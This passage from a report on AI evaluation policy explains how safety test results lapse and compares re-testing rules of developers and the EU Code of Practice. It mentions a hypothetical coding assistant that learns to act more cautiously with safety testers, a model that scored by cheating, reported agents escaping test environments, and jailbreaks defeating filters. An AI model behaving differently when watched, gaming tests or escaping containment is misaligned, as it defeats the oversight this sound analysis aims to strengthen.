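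Results can also go out of date in a way that favours the developer. If companies fix the kinds of flaw that the model can exploit, a decision to withhold the model may no longer make sense.

| What changes | Measurement | Inference | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training | True only of the old version | May fail | May fail |
| Better harness, tools or budget | True for the old set-up | May fail | May fail |
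| More or different users | Still true | Usually holds | May fail |
| Weaker safeguards | Still true | Still holds | May fail |
| Leaked or outgrown test questions | Still true, but hard to repeat | Hard to confirm again | Hard to confirm again |
| Learning during use | True only of the model on the test date | May fail | May fail |

### New training behind an old name

In ordinary software security, a finding identifies the exact software it applies to. A public record of a security flaw lists the affected versions of a program. An audit of a device's software gives a hash, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters the file.

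The provider of a hosted AI model such as GPT-4o can change the weights, filters, hardware or system prompt (the model's standing instructions) without changing the model's name. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, therefore divide a safety claim into two parts: that testers found a certain property in a particular configuration, and that the system now behind the name is that configuration. The test report supports only the first part, and an outsider usually has no way to check the second.

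In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o with training that gave too much weight to users' short-term approval, and the model became unusually agreeable. The company reversed the update within four days. The model's name stayed the same throughout, so researchers who had tested it days earlier could not know whether their findings still applied.

New training can also make a model more capable of dangerous tasks. Anthropic gave UK AISI two successive versions of a model, both called Mythos Preview. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the newer version was the first model to complete both of the institute's cyber ranges from start to finish. Someone who searched for the model by name and found only the institute's first evaluation would have missed this result.

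*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) measured how often such changes happen. A language model gives each candidate for its next token a probability, and some providers return the highest of these along with the answer. Every hour, the researchers sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints (the addresses through which customers' software reaches a model), asked for a single token in reply and recorded the probabilities. Because the probabilities fluctuate a little even when nothing has changed, they compared averages from adjacent 24-hour periods and counted only large shifts.

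In just over four months, the researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. If changes come at random at that rate, an endpoint has about a 42% chance of going a whole year without one. Thirty-four of the suspected changes affected models with public weights, which customers might expect to be the most stable. Two of the providers the researchers contacted said they could not share details, and two others did not reply.

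The method cannot distinguish new weights from new hardware or software, so some of the 37 changes may have had nothing to do with training. Not every change makes a model more dangerous, either. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists quantisation as a common change. Quantisation stores the weights less precisely, usually to save money, and is more likely to lower a score than to raise it.

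The evidence on OpenAI looks contradictory. Chauvin and colleagues found no changes on its 19 endpoints, but Ristea and Mavroudis found that none of six model names was stable. They recorded the code that OpenAI returns with each answer to identify the configuration behind it, collecting 69,600 codes between March and May 2026 with the same prompt and settings each time. The most stable name, a dated version of GPT-4o that OpenAI presents as fixed, still returned 37 different codes, and the most common one came with only 18.8% of answers.

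The two studies covered different months, but the most likely explanation is that the code changes with server and software updates that barely affect the model's answers. Evaluators can't use a code that changes this often to decide when to test again, and OpenAI now marks it as deprecated.

### Better tools around the same weights

A model's score can rise even if its weights never change. In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026), researchers replaced the tools and control software that a finished model had trained with. Its score rose on all three benchmarks, in one case from 52.2% to 54.2%.

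That gain is small, but *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) found larger ones when a stronger model built the harness. On one coding platform, a weaker model's score rose by 0.17 with a harness it built itself and by 0.31 with harnesses from stronger models. An old model may therefore improve whenever a new one comes out, because an attacker can have the new model build a harness for the old one. But the best harnesses succeeded partly because of regularities in the benchmark, so the gain on a real network could be smaller.

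A larger token budget can also raise the score of an unchanged model, as UK AISI's cyber ranges showed. McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at the institute, tested whether this holds in other subjects. They gave six models far larger budgets than usual on five benchmarks and let them submit answers repeatedly:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
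| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

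The FrontierMath figure is rough because the researchers used only 12 of its problems, but the differences between benchmarks are large enough to matter. A larger budget would hardly have changed a HealthBench score obtained with a small one, while a score on Humanity's Last Exam from the usual budget clearly understated what the models could do.

Hacking is one of the subjects where models score higher with more computing. On a separate set of 71 hacking challenges, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. Newer models also tended to reach higher scores at large token budgets, so a developer that tests every new model with the same small budget may underestimate each one by more than the last.

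Some coding agents can now change their own harness as they work. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) argues that frozen weights eventually limit what such an agent can do, but that its behaviour can still change before it reaches that limit. In the paper's example, an agent writes a script for testing code in isolation and keeps it for later rounds. It can then make repairs it previously could not check.

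Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also argue that safety frameworks schedule new assessments around training, so nobody examines a harness that an agent has rewritten between assessments. This criticism does not fully apply to OpenAI, which has committed to reassessing its evaluations as elicitation techniques change. The paper's main claim is still a hypothesis. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose testing it by keeping a model fixed and adding one tool at a time, but they did not run the experiment.

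### More users, or different ones

Giving more people access to a model can mean that the decision to release it is no longer justified, even if the evaluation score and the inference drawn from it still hold. In the earlier biological example, the developer accepts at most 10 expected deaths a year. The filters stop nine out of ten would-be attackers, and each one who gets through adds 0.2 expected deaths.

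Suppose the developer starts by selling only to vetted laboratories, which keeps out 1,500 of the 2,000 would-be attackers. The filters let through 50 of the remaining 500, so the model adds 10 expected deaths a year, just within the limit. A year later, the developer opens the model to everyone. Then 200 attackers get through and the model adds 40 expected deaths a year, even though it would get the same score on the virology test as before.

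A new group of users can also weaken the inference. A study of how much a model helps novices shows little about how much it would help trained virologists. The same problem arises with harmless uses. *Version Drift*, a newsletter post on evaluation, gives the example of a model that summarises English text well but may not do so in other languages.

A developer can't keep an ability scarce for long by restricting access to its own model. The best open models that run on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the leading models, according to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. Anyone can run such a model at home, where no company vets users or monitors requests. The comparison uses general benchmarks, so open models could be further behind in a specialised skill such as growing viruses. Still, a decision that relies on few people having an ability probably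 needs review within about a year, even if the developer's own model doesn't change.

### Safeguards that weaken

The filters stopped nine out of ten attackers on the day of the test, but they may not keep doing so. Suppose someone later finds a jailbreak that always works, and a quarter of the 2,000 would-be attackers learn it. Those 500 all get through, along with a tenth of the other 1,500, for a total of 650. Expected deaths rise from 40 a year to 130. If thieves publish the model's weights, the filters stop nobody and expected deaths rise to 400 a year.

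Barnett and Thiergart point out that a misuse evaluation is reliable only while testers are better than attackers. That lead can disappear after release, because attackers have more time and lose nothing when an attempt fails, so they can keep trying until one of them finds a way to misuse the model.

Protection can also fail without a new attack. Chauvin and colleagues describe three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X received a version of Grok with an altered system prompt. Two were blamed on rogue employees and one on a faulty update. Late that year, reports emerged that Grok could produce sexualised images of minors. Regulators in Europe and the US acted quickly, but Ristea and Mavroudis note that it is still unclear which version produced the images and which version xAI released to fix the problem.

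These are single incidents and don't show how fast filters usually weaken. Developers also repair filters when they learn of a new jailbreak, so protection can also improve. A filter test from six months ago is therefore weak evidence of how well the filters work today.

### Leaked and outgrown tests

If the answers to a test leak after a model has taken it, the old score remains valid, but repeating the test can give a misleading score. Suppose the solutions to 8 of the 100 cyberattack tasks appear online, and the fictional model can now search the web. It solves those 8 and 15% of the other 92, or about 22 in total. Based on that score, the developer would hold back the model even though it had become no better at hacking.

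Developers can also train models for a particular test, a practice known as "benchmark-maxxing". Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* warns that better scores may come from this practice as well as from greater general ability. If the next version of the fictional model solves 24 tasks, its developer can't immediately tell how much of the rise would carry over to a real network.

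A test can also become too easy. If three successive models solve 90, 94 and 96 of the 100 tasks, their scores no longer help to distinguish a model that can break into a real company from one that is only very good at short exercises. McFadyen and colleagues observe that evaluators are moving to harder and longer tasks as models approach the maximum score on the leading benchmarks. But evaluators then can't compare a new model directly with the one that scored 15 unless they also run the old model on the new test. *Version Drift* recommends keeping one set of tasks fixed, to detect change, and constantly renewing another.

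The measurement itself stops being valid only if someone finds a mistake in it. For example, METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 fell by about half after reviewers removed the successes the model had achieved by cheating.

### Models that learn during deployment

Current models learn in separate phases. A developer trains a model, freezes its weights, tests it and releases it. The weights stay the same until the next update, even when the model recalls a user's name, which it does by looking up stored text.

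Under continual learning, a model's weights would change while people use it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) examines the consequences for an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, which learns whenever a user accepts, rejects or corrects its suggestions.

Suppose CodeBot passes its tests and customers then use it for six months. Some are security researchers who ask about software flaws for legitimate reasons, and CodeBot learns more from them about how to exploit those flaws. Other customers object when it refuses a request. Most of them also have legitimate reasons, so CodeBot learns that giving in usually satisfies people, and it refuses less often. It might also learn to recognise the formal, systematic style of safety testers and behave more cautiously with them than with other users. The original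 test results would then no longer describe how CodeBot behaves, even though nobody attacked it or intended these changes.

More frequent testing would not fully solve this, because the model would also learn from the tests and might learn to pass them without becoming safer. The initiative proposes instead to check inside the model after each update to see whether the mechanisms behind its refusals are still there. It acknowledges that researchers do not yet have mature tools for this.

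CodeBot is a thought experiment, and the initiative wrote in January 2026 that continual learning had not yet reached leading models at scale. The agents that Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues describe are an intermediate case. They keep improvements in saved scripts and tools, so an auditor who checks only the weights would find no change.

Both the initiative and *Version Drift* use the term "half-life" for evaluations. The term suits a model that learns a little from every conversation, but is misleading for today's models, which mostly change in jumps. A result can stay valid for months and then become worthless the day a provider installs new weights.

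### How long before 15 becomes 20?

Although improvements come in jumps, a steady growth rate is useful for a rough estimate of how long a passing score will last. Let s be the model's score today, L the cut-off and g the monthly growth in the score as people build better harnesses. After t months the score is s × (1 + g)^t. Setting this equal to L and solving for t gives the time left:

T = ln(L / s) / ln(1 + g)

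For a score of 15, a cut-off of 20 and growth of 3% a month, T is 0.288 / 0.0296, or 9.7 months. The 3% is an assumption made for the example, and the answer depends heavily on it:

| Assumed growth per month | Months from 15 to 20 | Months from 22 to 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 29 | 31 |
| 3% | 9.7 | 10.5 |
| 5% | 5.9 | 6.4 |
| 10% | 3.0 | 3.3 |

The calculation from 15 to 20 treats the measured score as the model's true rate. But a model with a true rate of 22% would score 15 or lower about 5% of the time, so the developer can't comfortably rule out 22%. Starting from 22, the formula gives about minus three months, which would mean the model was already over the cut-off when the developer tested it.

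The last column applies if real danger starts at 30 tasks, as in the example of the EU's Code of Practice. Even a model with a true rate of 22% would then take more than ten months to become dangerous at 3% growth. A safety margin therefore also delays the point at which an improving model becomes dangerous. But if the measured rate is too low by chance, that error takes up part of the margin, and only the rest is left for later improvement.

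Real gains vary widely in size. The better tools in *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* raised one score by just under 4% of its original value, little more than one month's growth at 3%. The largest gain on UK AISI's cyber ranges was 59%, from a token budget ten times as large, which equals almost 16 months' growth at once. The formula is therefore better for comparing assumptions than for predicting a date.

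### The falling price of an attack

A developer may decide to release a model partly because misusing it is expensive. Suppose an attack needs $100,000 worth of computing, and the developer reasons that few criminals will spend that much.

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If the same holds for attacks, the $100,000 attack will cost about $7,700 after one year (100,000 / 13) and about $590 after two. A small criminal gang could then easily afford an attack that was beyond its means a year earlier.

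The estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. At different dates, its researchers looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

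The estimate follows whichever model is cheapest, including new models as they come out. Since o3-mini and Luna are different models, comparing them does not show that o3-mini became cheaper to run or better at science. Similarly, the fictional model will not solve more than 15 tasks just because a rival starts selling the same ability for less. The developer's judgement about the world goes out of date instead, in this case its belief that only well-funded attackers can afford such an attack.

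The pace also depends on how new the ability is. Roodman and Bye find that costs fall 75-fold a year when models first reach a given score, but 4.7-fold a year two years later. If each rate held for a full year, the $100,000 attack would then cost about $1,300 or $21,000. Other estimates also vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate of a 24.5-fold yearly fall on one mathematics test and a 3.2-fold fall on another.

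None of these benchmarks measures attacks. A reader who commented on Roodman and Bye's article expected the cost of finished work to fall more slowly than the cost of a test score. Finished work also requires retries, checking and people. Cheaper computing reduces the total even less when most of the expense is physical. If a biological attack requires $900,000 of laboratory work and $100,000 of computing, a 13-fold fall in the price of computing reduces the total from $1 million to about $908,000. For cyberattacks, computing may be most of the cost, but that cost can already be so low that further price falls make little difference. GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on the UK institute's simulated network had a median cost of $168, which would deter almost nobody.

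*Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk on testing AI, describes how reasoning models do better when more is spent on running them, and how whatever they can do at high cost soon becomes cheap. If a developer tests only with the budget of today's criminals, the result may be out of date within a year. Testing with 13 times that budget would give the developer an early view of what the same criminals could afford to do a year later, though they would probably use a newer model.

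## Rules for when a result lapses and what happens then

A validity period is the time or range of conditions within which a developer may use a test result to support a decision. When the period ends, the result lapses. The model may be no more dangerous than before, but the developer can no longer assume so and has to test again or find other evidence.

Developers can decide when a result lapses in three ways:

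- **A fixed period:** the result expires on a set date, for example six months after the test, even if nothing has changed.
- **Re-test triggers:** the result stands until a listed event, such as new weights or a new tool, calls for a fresh evaluation.
- **Continuous monitoring:** staff watch how people use the model and start a new assessment when they see something worrying.

### One model, three events

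Suppose the fictional developer releases its model on 1 January with a score of 15 and a cut-off of 20. This example ignores chance variation in scores to keep the dates clear.

On 1 March, outside programmers publish a free tool for analysing software, and the same model solves 21 tasks with it. On 1 August, the developer releases a version that has been fine-tuned, or trained further, to improve its coding. This version solves 26 tasks with the new tool but only 18 with the harness from January. On 1 October, someone posts a jailbreak that gets past the filters every time.

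If results expire after six months and testing takes a month, the developer learns of the score of 21 on 1 August, five months after the tool appeared. If that result stays valid for another six months even if the developer changes the model, nobody tests the fine-tuned version until January. The January test would reveal the higher score but not the jailbreak, because testers measure ability with a version that doesn't refuse requests. Someone would have to test the filters separately to find the jailbreak.

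Re-test triggers work best for changes the developer makes itself. A rule requiring a new test for new weights catches the fine-tuned version before release, provided the testers use the new tool. With January's harness, they would get 18 and approve the model. The new tool came from outsiders, so it doesn't trigger a test unless the developer has promised to track outside tools. The jailbreak triggers a test only when someone tells the company about it.

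Monitoring is the best of the three at noticing the jailbreak. Suppose staff check a random 1% of conversations and recognise half of the malicious ones they see, so each malicious conversation has a 0.5% chance of being caught. If attackers use the jailbreak in 100 conversations a day, the chance of catching at least one within five days is 1 − 0.995^500, or about 92%. But a single attacker who uses it in two conversations a day has a 74% chance of going unnoticed for a month, which is a serious weakness if one success could be a catastrophe. Monitoring also can't measure ability. In March, staff might see many customers using the new tool, but they would need a test to find out that the score had risen to 21.

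A fixed period requires the same amount of testing whether or not anything has changed. With five models on sale and a month of testing for each, six-month periods take up ten months of a test team's time every year, and three-month periods take up twenty. With triggers, the amount of testing depends on how often the developer changes its models. A company that ships small updates every week will want the rule to cover only "material" changes, and then someone has to decide which changes are material. Monitoring needs permanent staff and access to customers' conversations, and it is impossible if customers run the model on their own computers.

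### Anthropic's intervals

Anthropic has changed its schedule twice since its first policy:

| Policy | What starts a new test or report |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months |
| October 2024 | A fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other methods |
| Since February 2026 | A Risk Report every three to six months, with separate analyses of some new models in between |

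Effective compute is training compute adjusted for improvements in training methods. If a new method lets a developer reach the same performance with half the compute, then a model trained with that method and the original amount of compute has twice the effective compute.

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic defined the sixfold buffer as the gap in effective compute between the point where its tests gave a warning and the level of real concern. If a model just sets off the warning at W, the level of real concern is 6W. In the worst case, a model passes at slightly under W and is next tested at 4W. It is then well over the warning line but would still need a 1.5-fold increase to reach 6W. This remaining gap was meant to let training continue during testing. The three-month limit covered improvements in fine-tuning and tools.

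In 2024, Anthropic completed a round of tests three days after its three-month limit. Anthropic says the delay let teams improve their elicitation and produced better evaluations. It extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. According to the changelog, the three-month schedule had forced teams to put frequent testing ahead of more thorough tests and better methods, which is a stronger reason to double the interval than a three-day delay.

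A simple calculation shows that this reason could be sound. If a model crosses the threshold at a random moment, the next test is on average half an interval away, which is 1.5 months on the short schedule and 3 on the long one. Suppose that a rushed test detects the problem 60% of the time and a thorough one 95% of the time. Each miss costs another full interval, and the average number of misses before a detection is (1 − p) / p, where p is the detection rate. The average delay is then

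1.5 + 0.67 × 3 = 3.5 months with rushed tests, and

3 + 0.05 × 6 = 3.3 months with thorough ones.

These detection rates are invented, and the formula treats each miss as independent. In practice, a rushed test that misses something because of a weak harness will probably miss it again for the same reason, which strengthens the case for fewer, better tests.

A developer can also run quick checks often and thorough tests less often. Anthropic's 2024 policy partly did this. The company first ran a preliminary assessment to see whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully tested, and needed to test further only if it was. But the policy set no interval for these preliminary checks. It counted the six months in calendar time because the company had no way to measure how much fine-tuning and tools had improved. The policy aimed for full testing to finish within about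 a month.

The same revision dropped the sixfold buffer because the science of evaluation was not yet advanced enough for anyone to predict confidently how large a buffer should be. Testers instead forecast informally how far scores would rise before the next round. This was more honest than using a number nobody could justify, but it left outsiders less able to assess the interval between tests. The interval limits how much a model can change, and without a buffer they can't tell whether that much change is safe.

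The 2026 policy sets dates for reports but no longer for tests. Each Risk Report covers all of Anthropic's public models as of a "coverage date", which since July 2026 may be up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic expects this to make thorough reports easier to produce, because staff no longer have to add very recent changes at short notice. If the company publishes every six months, the information in the newest report can be seven months old just before the next one appears. Roodman and Bye estimated that prices fall 13-fold a year, and at that rate the cost of reaching a given score falls about 4.5-fold in seven months. Each report must give evaluation results for the models it covers, but the policy doesn't require the company to run the tests again.

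Two events call for an analysis between regular reports. One is the public release of a model significantly more capable than any whose risks Anthropic has publicly analysed. The other is a finding that a model in use inside the company could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, in which case Anthropic has 30 days to complete the analysis. Both triggers concern new models, so if an outside tool makes an old model more dangerous, the analysis can wait until the next regular report.

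Google DeepMind has also moved away from fixed intervals. In its first framework, from May 2024, the company aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. A sixfold buffer like Anthropic's would have left no margin with a sixfold interval. In February 2025, the company dropped both numbers and said it intended to test its most powerful models regularly. Outsiders who don't know how much time passes between tests can't check whether the company's alert thresholds come early enough.

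### The EU Code's rules on updates

The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) has the most detailed rules, which combine fixed dates, triggers and monitoring.

Under Measure 1.2, a company runs lighter tests at "trigger points" throughout a model's life. It chooses these points, but must describe and justify them in its safety framework. They may depend on time, training compute, the stage of development, who has access, the computing power available for each answer, or the model's "affordances", which include the tools it can use. The lighter tests can be automated and don't have to meet the Code's standards for full evaluations. The company also monitors the model after release and takes serious incidents into account. If any of this raises concern, it widens the assessment or starts a full one.

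A company must do a full assessment before it puts a model on the market, and again whenever it has to update its Model Report, in which it explains to the EU's AI Office why the risks are acceptable. It may reuse any parts of earlier assessments that are still appropriate. After giving the model a hacking tool, for example, it could keep its virology results and repeat only the cyber tests. This saves work, but the company itself judges which results still apply.

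Measure 1.3 applies the same approach to the framework. After putting a model on the market, a company must review the framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to believe that the framework is no longer adequate or that the company is no longer following it. The review must look 12 months ahead and list any cases in which the company broke its own rules.

#### When a Model Report needs an update

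Measure 7.6 requires an update when a company has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risks. The Code gives five examples:

- A condition that the company listed in advance has come true.
- The model's capabilities, tendencies or affordances have changed materially, or will, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing power per answer.
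- People use the model in materially different ways, or developers have built it into different products.
- The model, or a similar one, has been involved in a serious incident or near miss.
- Outside developments suggest that the assessment was materially inaccurate, for example because testing methods have greatly improved.

The list in the first example comes from Measure 7.2, which requires each report to set out the foreseeable conditions that would make the company's argument fail. The fictional developer could have written in January that its argument would no longer hold if any public tool raised the score above 18. The tool released in March would then have met that condition, and the developer would have had little room to argue that the change was not material. A vague condition such as "significant advances in tooling" would have left much more room for that argument.

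Deadlines depend on whether the company made the change. If the company deliberately changes a model, it must finish the full assessment and the updated report before the new version goes on the market. The company could therefore not have relied on July's test to sell the fictional fine-tune. For changes from outside, such as the March tool or the October jailbreak, the company need only finish "within a reasonable amount of time" after it learns of them. After approving an update, it has five business days to give the AI Office access. The office may accept a delay of up to 15 business days if it believes the company is acting in good faith and has an interim report.

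A company must also send the AI Office an updated report, based on a full assessment, at least every six months for its most capable models on the market. It can skip this update in any of three cases: the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances have not changed since the last report, a more capable model will be on the market in less than a month, or the model counts as similarly safe as, or safer than, a suitable reference model.

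The first exemption makes sense for a model that is the same in every respect. But the company can't know that the model's capabilities are unchanged without some testing, so the exemption is only as reliable as the lighter tests under Measure 1.2. The six-month rule also offers little protection against older models. Once a company releases a stronger model, its previous one may no longer be among its most capable, even if millions of people still use it. Only the event-based rule would then apply to the older model.

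OpenAI's version of the six-month rule is worded more loosely. OpenAI commits to deciding every six months *whether* to update the report on its most capable models, and considers no update necessary if their capabilities have not "materially" changed. The Code's exemption omits "materially" and also requires unchanged tendencies and affordances. A model that gained a web browser but scored the same on every test could be exempt under OpenAI's wording but not under the Code's. However, OpenAI describes the document containing this rule as a public summary, so its internal rule may be stricter. It also separately promises an update if new uses or integrations materially increase the risk.

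### What regulators could enforce by December 2026

The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply in 2025. But the European Commission could not investigate breaches or impose fines until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Since then it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus postponed other parts of the Act, but not the duties for general-purpose models. The rules for high-risk AI systems now start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system (Help Net Security, 2026, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*).

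The Code is voluntary, so the six-month update is not itself a legal requirement. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, along with xAI for the safety chapter only. Meta has not signed, so it can propose a different schedule, but it still has to assess and reduce the risks from any model the Act classes as posing systemic risk.

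The AI Office has limited means to check every update. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began. If 10 companies each updated three models monthly, the unit would have 360 changes a year to check, or ten per staff member, in addition to any new models. The office therefore depends heavily on companies to recognise and report material changes.

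In late August, within weeks of gaining its new powers, the office sent its first formal requests for information, some of which covered safety, outside evaluation and monitoring after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate a model itself.

In early November, the European Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, as saying that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press and that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. If so, rules that rely on monitoring have a serious gap, because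 companies can't report incidents they haven't noticed.

The Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A Commission spokesperson said it had so far only sent requests for information. The agents escaped during testing, and the Act has exemptions for research, so these cases may depend on how companies assess risk before release. They could still matter for Measure 7.6, under which a near miss with a *similar* model is a reason to update a report. No public decision yet shows how strictly the office will interpret "material" or "reasonable".

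California's SB 53 requires large developers to review their safety frameworks at least once a year and to publish a report with each new or substantially modified frontier model. The law sets no expiry date for test results on an unchanged model. Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028.

### Changes and renewals for medical devices

Medical regulators have much longer experience with products that change after approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of AI medical devices agree some changes with it in advance, under a power Congress confirmed in 2022. In a "predetermined change control plan", the maker describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan along with the device, the maker can make those changes without a new application, as long as each one passes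 the agreed tests. Significant changes outside the plan generally need a new application.

A company might use such a plan for software that finds tumours on X-rays. It could retrain the software on images from a new scanner and release the new version if it still finds at least 95% of the tumours in a fixed test set. The fictional developer could have a similar plan for fine-tuned versions, with a limit of 11 tasks solved using the best public tools. The plan would let it release most updates quickly and prevent it from picking a more convenient test after seeing a score.

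The comparison fails in several ways. X-ray software has one stated purpose, and doctors can establish the right answers. A general-purpose model has countless uses, so a plan that covers hacking might overlook a new ability in chemistry. The plan also covers only changes the maker chooses, so it would have covered the August fine-tune but not the March tool or the October jailbreak. Finally, the FDA has to approve the plan, while an AI developer usually writes and approves its own.

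Periodic surveillance of certified products makes the maker responsible for renewal. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, as adopted in 2017, certificates last at most five years. The independent body that issued the certificate audits the maker at least once every 12 months and makes an unannounced visit at least once every five years. During the unannounced visits, inspectors normally test samples to check that the factory is still making the device they approved.

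An inspector could make the same kind of unannounced check on an AI model, confirming that the weights behind its public name are the ones evaluators tested, which outsiders usually can't find out today. For most devices, matching the tested version is nearly enough to be safe, but an unchanged AI model, unlike a heart valve, can become more dangerous when someone publishes a new way to use it. New AI models also come out much faster than new devices. OpenAI went from preparing GPT-5.6 for release in June 2026 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so yearly visits would have missed whole generations of models, and a five-year certificate would outlast nearly all of them.

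### After a result lapses

A rule about when results lapse has little force if a lapse has no consequences, because a developer that expects a bad score can postpone the test and keep selling the model. If the model must come off the market as soon as its result expires, the developer has a strong reason to test on time, but a small delay could cut hospitals and businesses off from a safe model they depend on.

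A grace period avoids that, but it leaves a risk that depends on who can use the model. In the earlier biological example, the model added 40 expected deaths a year when anyone could use it and 10 when only vetted laboratories could. A three-month grace period would therefore add 10 expected deaths with open access and 2.5 with vetted access. If a quarter of the would-be attackers had learned a jailbreak that always works, the open-access figure would rise to about 33. Nobody would know which figure applied until the new assessment was finished, which is a good reason to restrict access first and test afterwards.

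How long a developer has to respond should depend on why the result lapsed. If the result reached its expiry date and nothing else has happened, continuing normal service for a few weeks is probably a small risk. A working jailbreak is direct evidence of a problem, so the developer should tighten access the same day.

Anthropic's early policies set out several intermediate steps. Under the 2023 version, if Anthropic discovered that it had under-tested a released model and that the model could pass the danger tests, it would stop supplying new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. It expected the sixfold buffer to make full withdrawal unnecessary in most cases. The 2024 version covered models that needed stronger safeguards than the company could provide immediately. Anthropic could block some answers, switch to a weaker model for a dangerous subject or make its monitoring more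 sensitive. If these measures were not enough, it would withdraw the model and replace it with a less capable one. If it couldn't protect the weights adequately, it would delete them.

The current policy doesn't specify what happens to a model if its Risk Report is late. Staff can report a breach internally, and Anthropic commissions an outside review of its procedures about once a year, but customers could keep using the model in the meantime. Measure 4.2 of the EU Code can oblige a company to restrict or withdraw a model, but only once the company has found the risk unacceptable or likely to become so. A company that is slow to reassess may take longer to reach that conclusion.

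For its cyber model, the fictional developer could commit to a schedule like this:

| Time since the result lapsed | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| First 30 days | Keeps serving existing customers but accepts no new ones |
| 31 to 90 days | Limits hacking-related functions to vetted customers |
| After 90 days | Replaces the model with an older one whose result is still valid |
| At any time, if there is evidence of danger | Goes straight to the second or third step |

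The last full step works only if the developer keeps an older model ready and its tests up to date. Customers would also need to know the schedule when they sign up, so that they can plan for a replacement.

### When the weights are public

All these measures assume that the developer controls access to the model. Once it has published the weights, it can delete the download page, but it can't delete other people's copies, add filters to them, monitor their use or switch them off. Published weights are harder to recall than a hosted model, which the developer can withdraw within minutes, or a faulty medical device, which the maker can ask hospitals to send back.

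Filters built into a model give little protection once its weights are released, because users can remove them with further training. In 2023, Anthropic warned that safeguard tests might be difficult or impossible to pass for a model with dangerous abilities if the company released the weights. Under the EU Code, the duty to protect weights from theft ends when anyone can download them. Samwald and colleagues do not exempt models with downloadable weights from updates to the Model Report, but after a bad result the company can do little except stop distribution, warn the authorities and help potential victims prepare.

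The developer therefore has to allow for future improvements before it publishes the weights. Suppose again that better tools raise the score by 3% a month. If the developer hosts the model, tests it every six months and needs a month for each test, the score can grow by a factor of 1.03^7, or 1.23, before a new result arrives. To stay under 20, the model may solve at most 16 tasks at the start, so a score of 15 is acceptable. If the developer publishes the weights and wants the score to stay under 20 for three years, it has to allow for growth by a factor of 1.03^36, or 2.9, so the model may solve at most 6 tasks at the start. Allowing for chance would lower both limits.

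Three years is an arbitrary horizon, and the copies will last longer. Attackers may have little use for a three-year-old model if newer and stronger ones are freely available, but the old release would matter less only because other developers had published something more dangerous.

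## What makes an evaluator acceptable

Expiry dates and re-test triggers govern what happens to a score after someone has reported it. Whether anyone else should believe the score depends partly on who ran the test. Four things matter:

- **Competence:** the evaluator can bring out the model's best performance and recognise a misleading result.
- **Independence:** the evaluator loses nothing by reporting a score the developer dislikes.
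- **Access:** the evaluator has the right version of the model, enough information about it and enough time.
- **A checkable method:** someone else could repeat the test, or at least inspect the records, and find a mistake.

Hardly any evaluator does well on all four, and improving one often makes another worse.

### Why the developer sees the most

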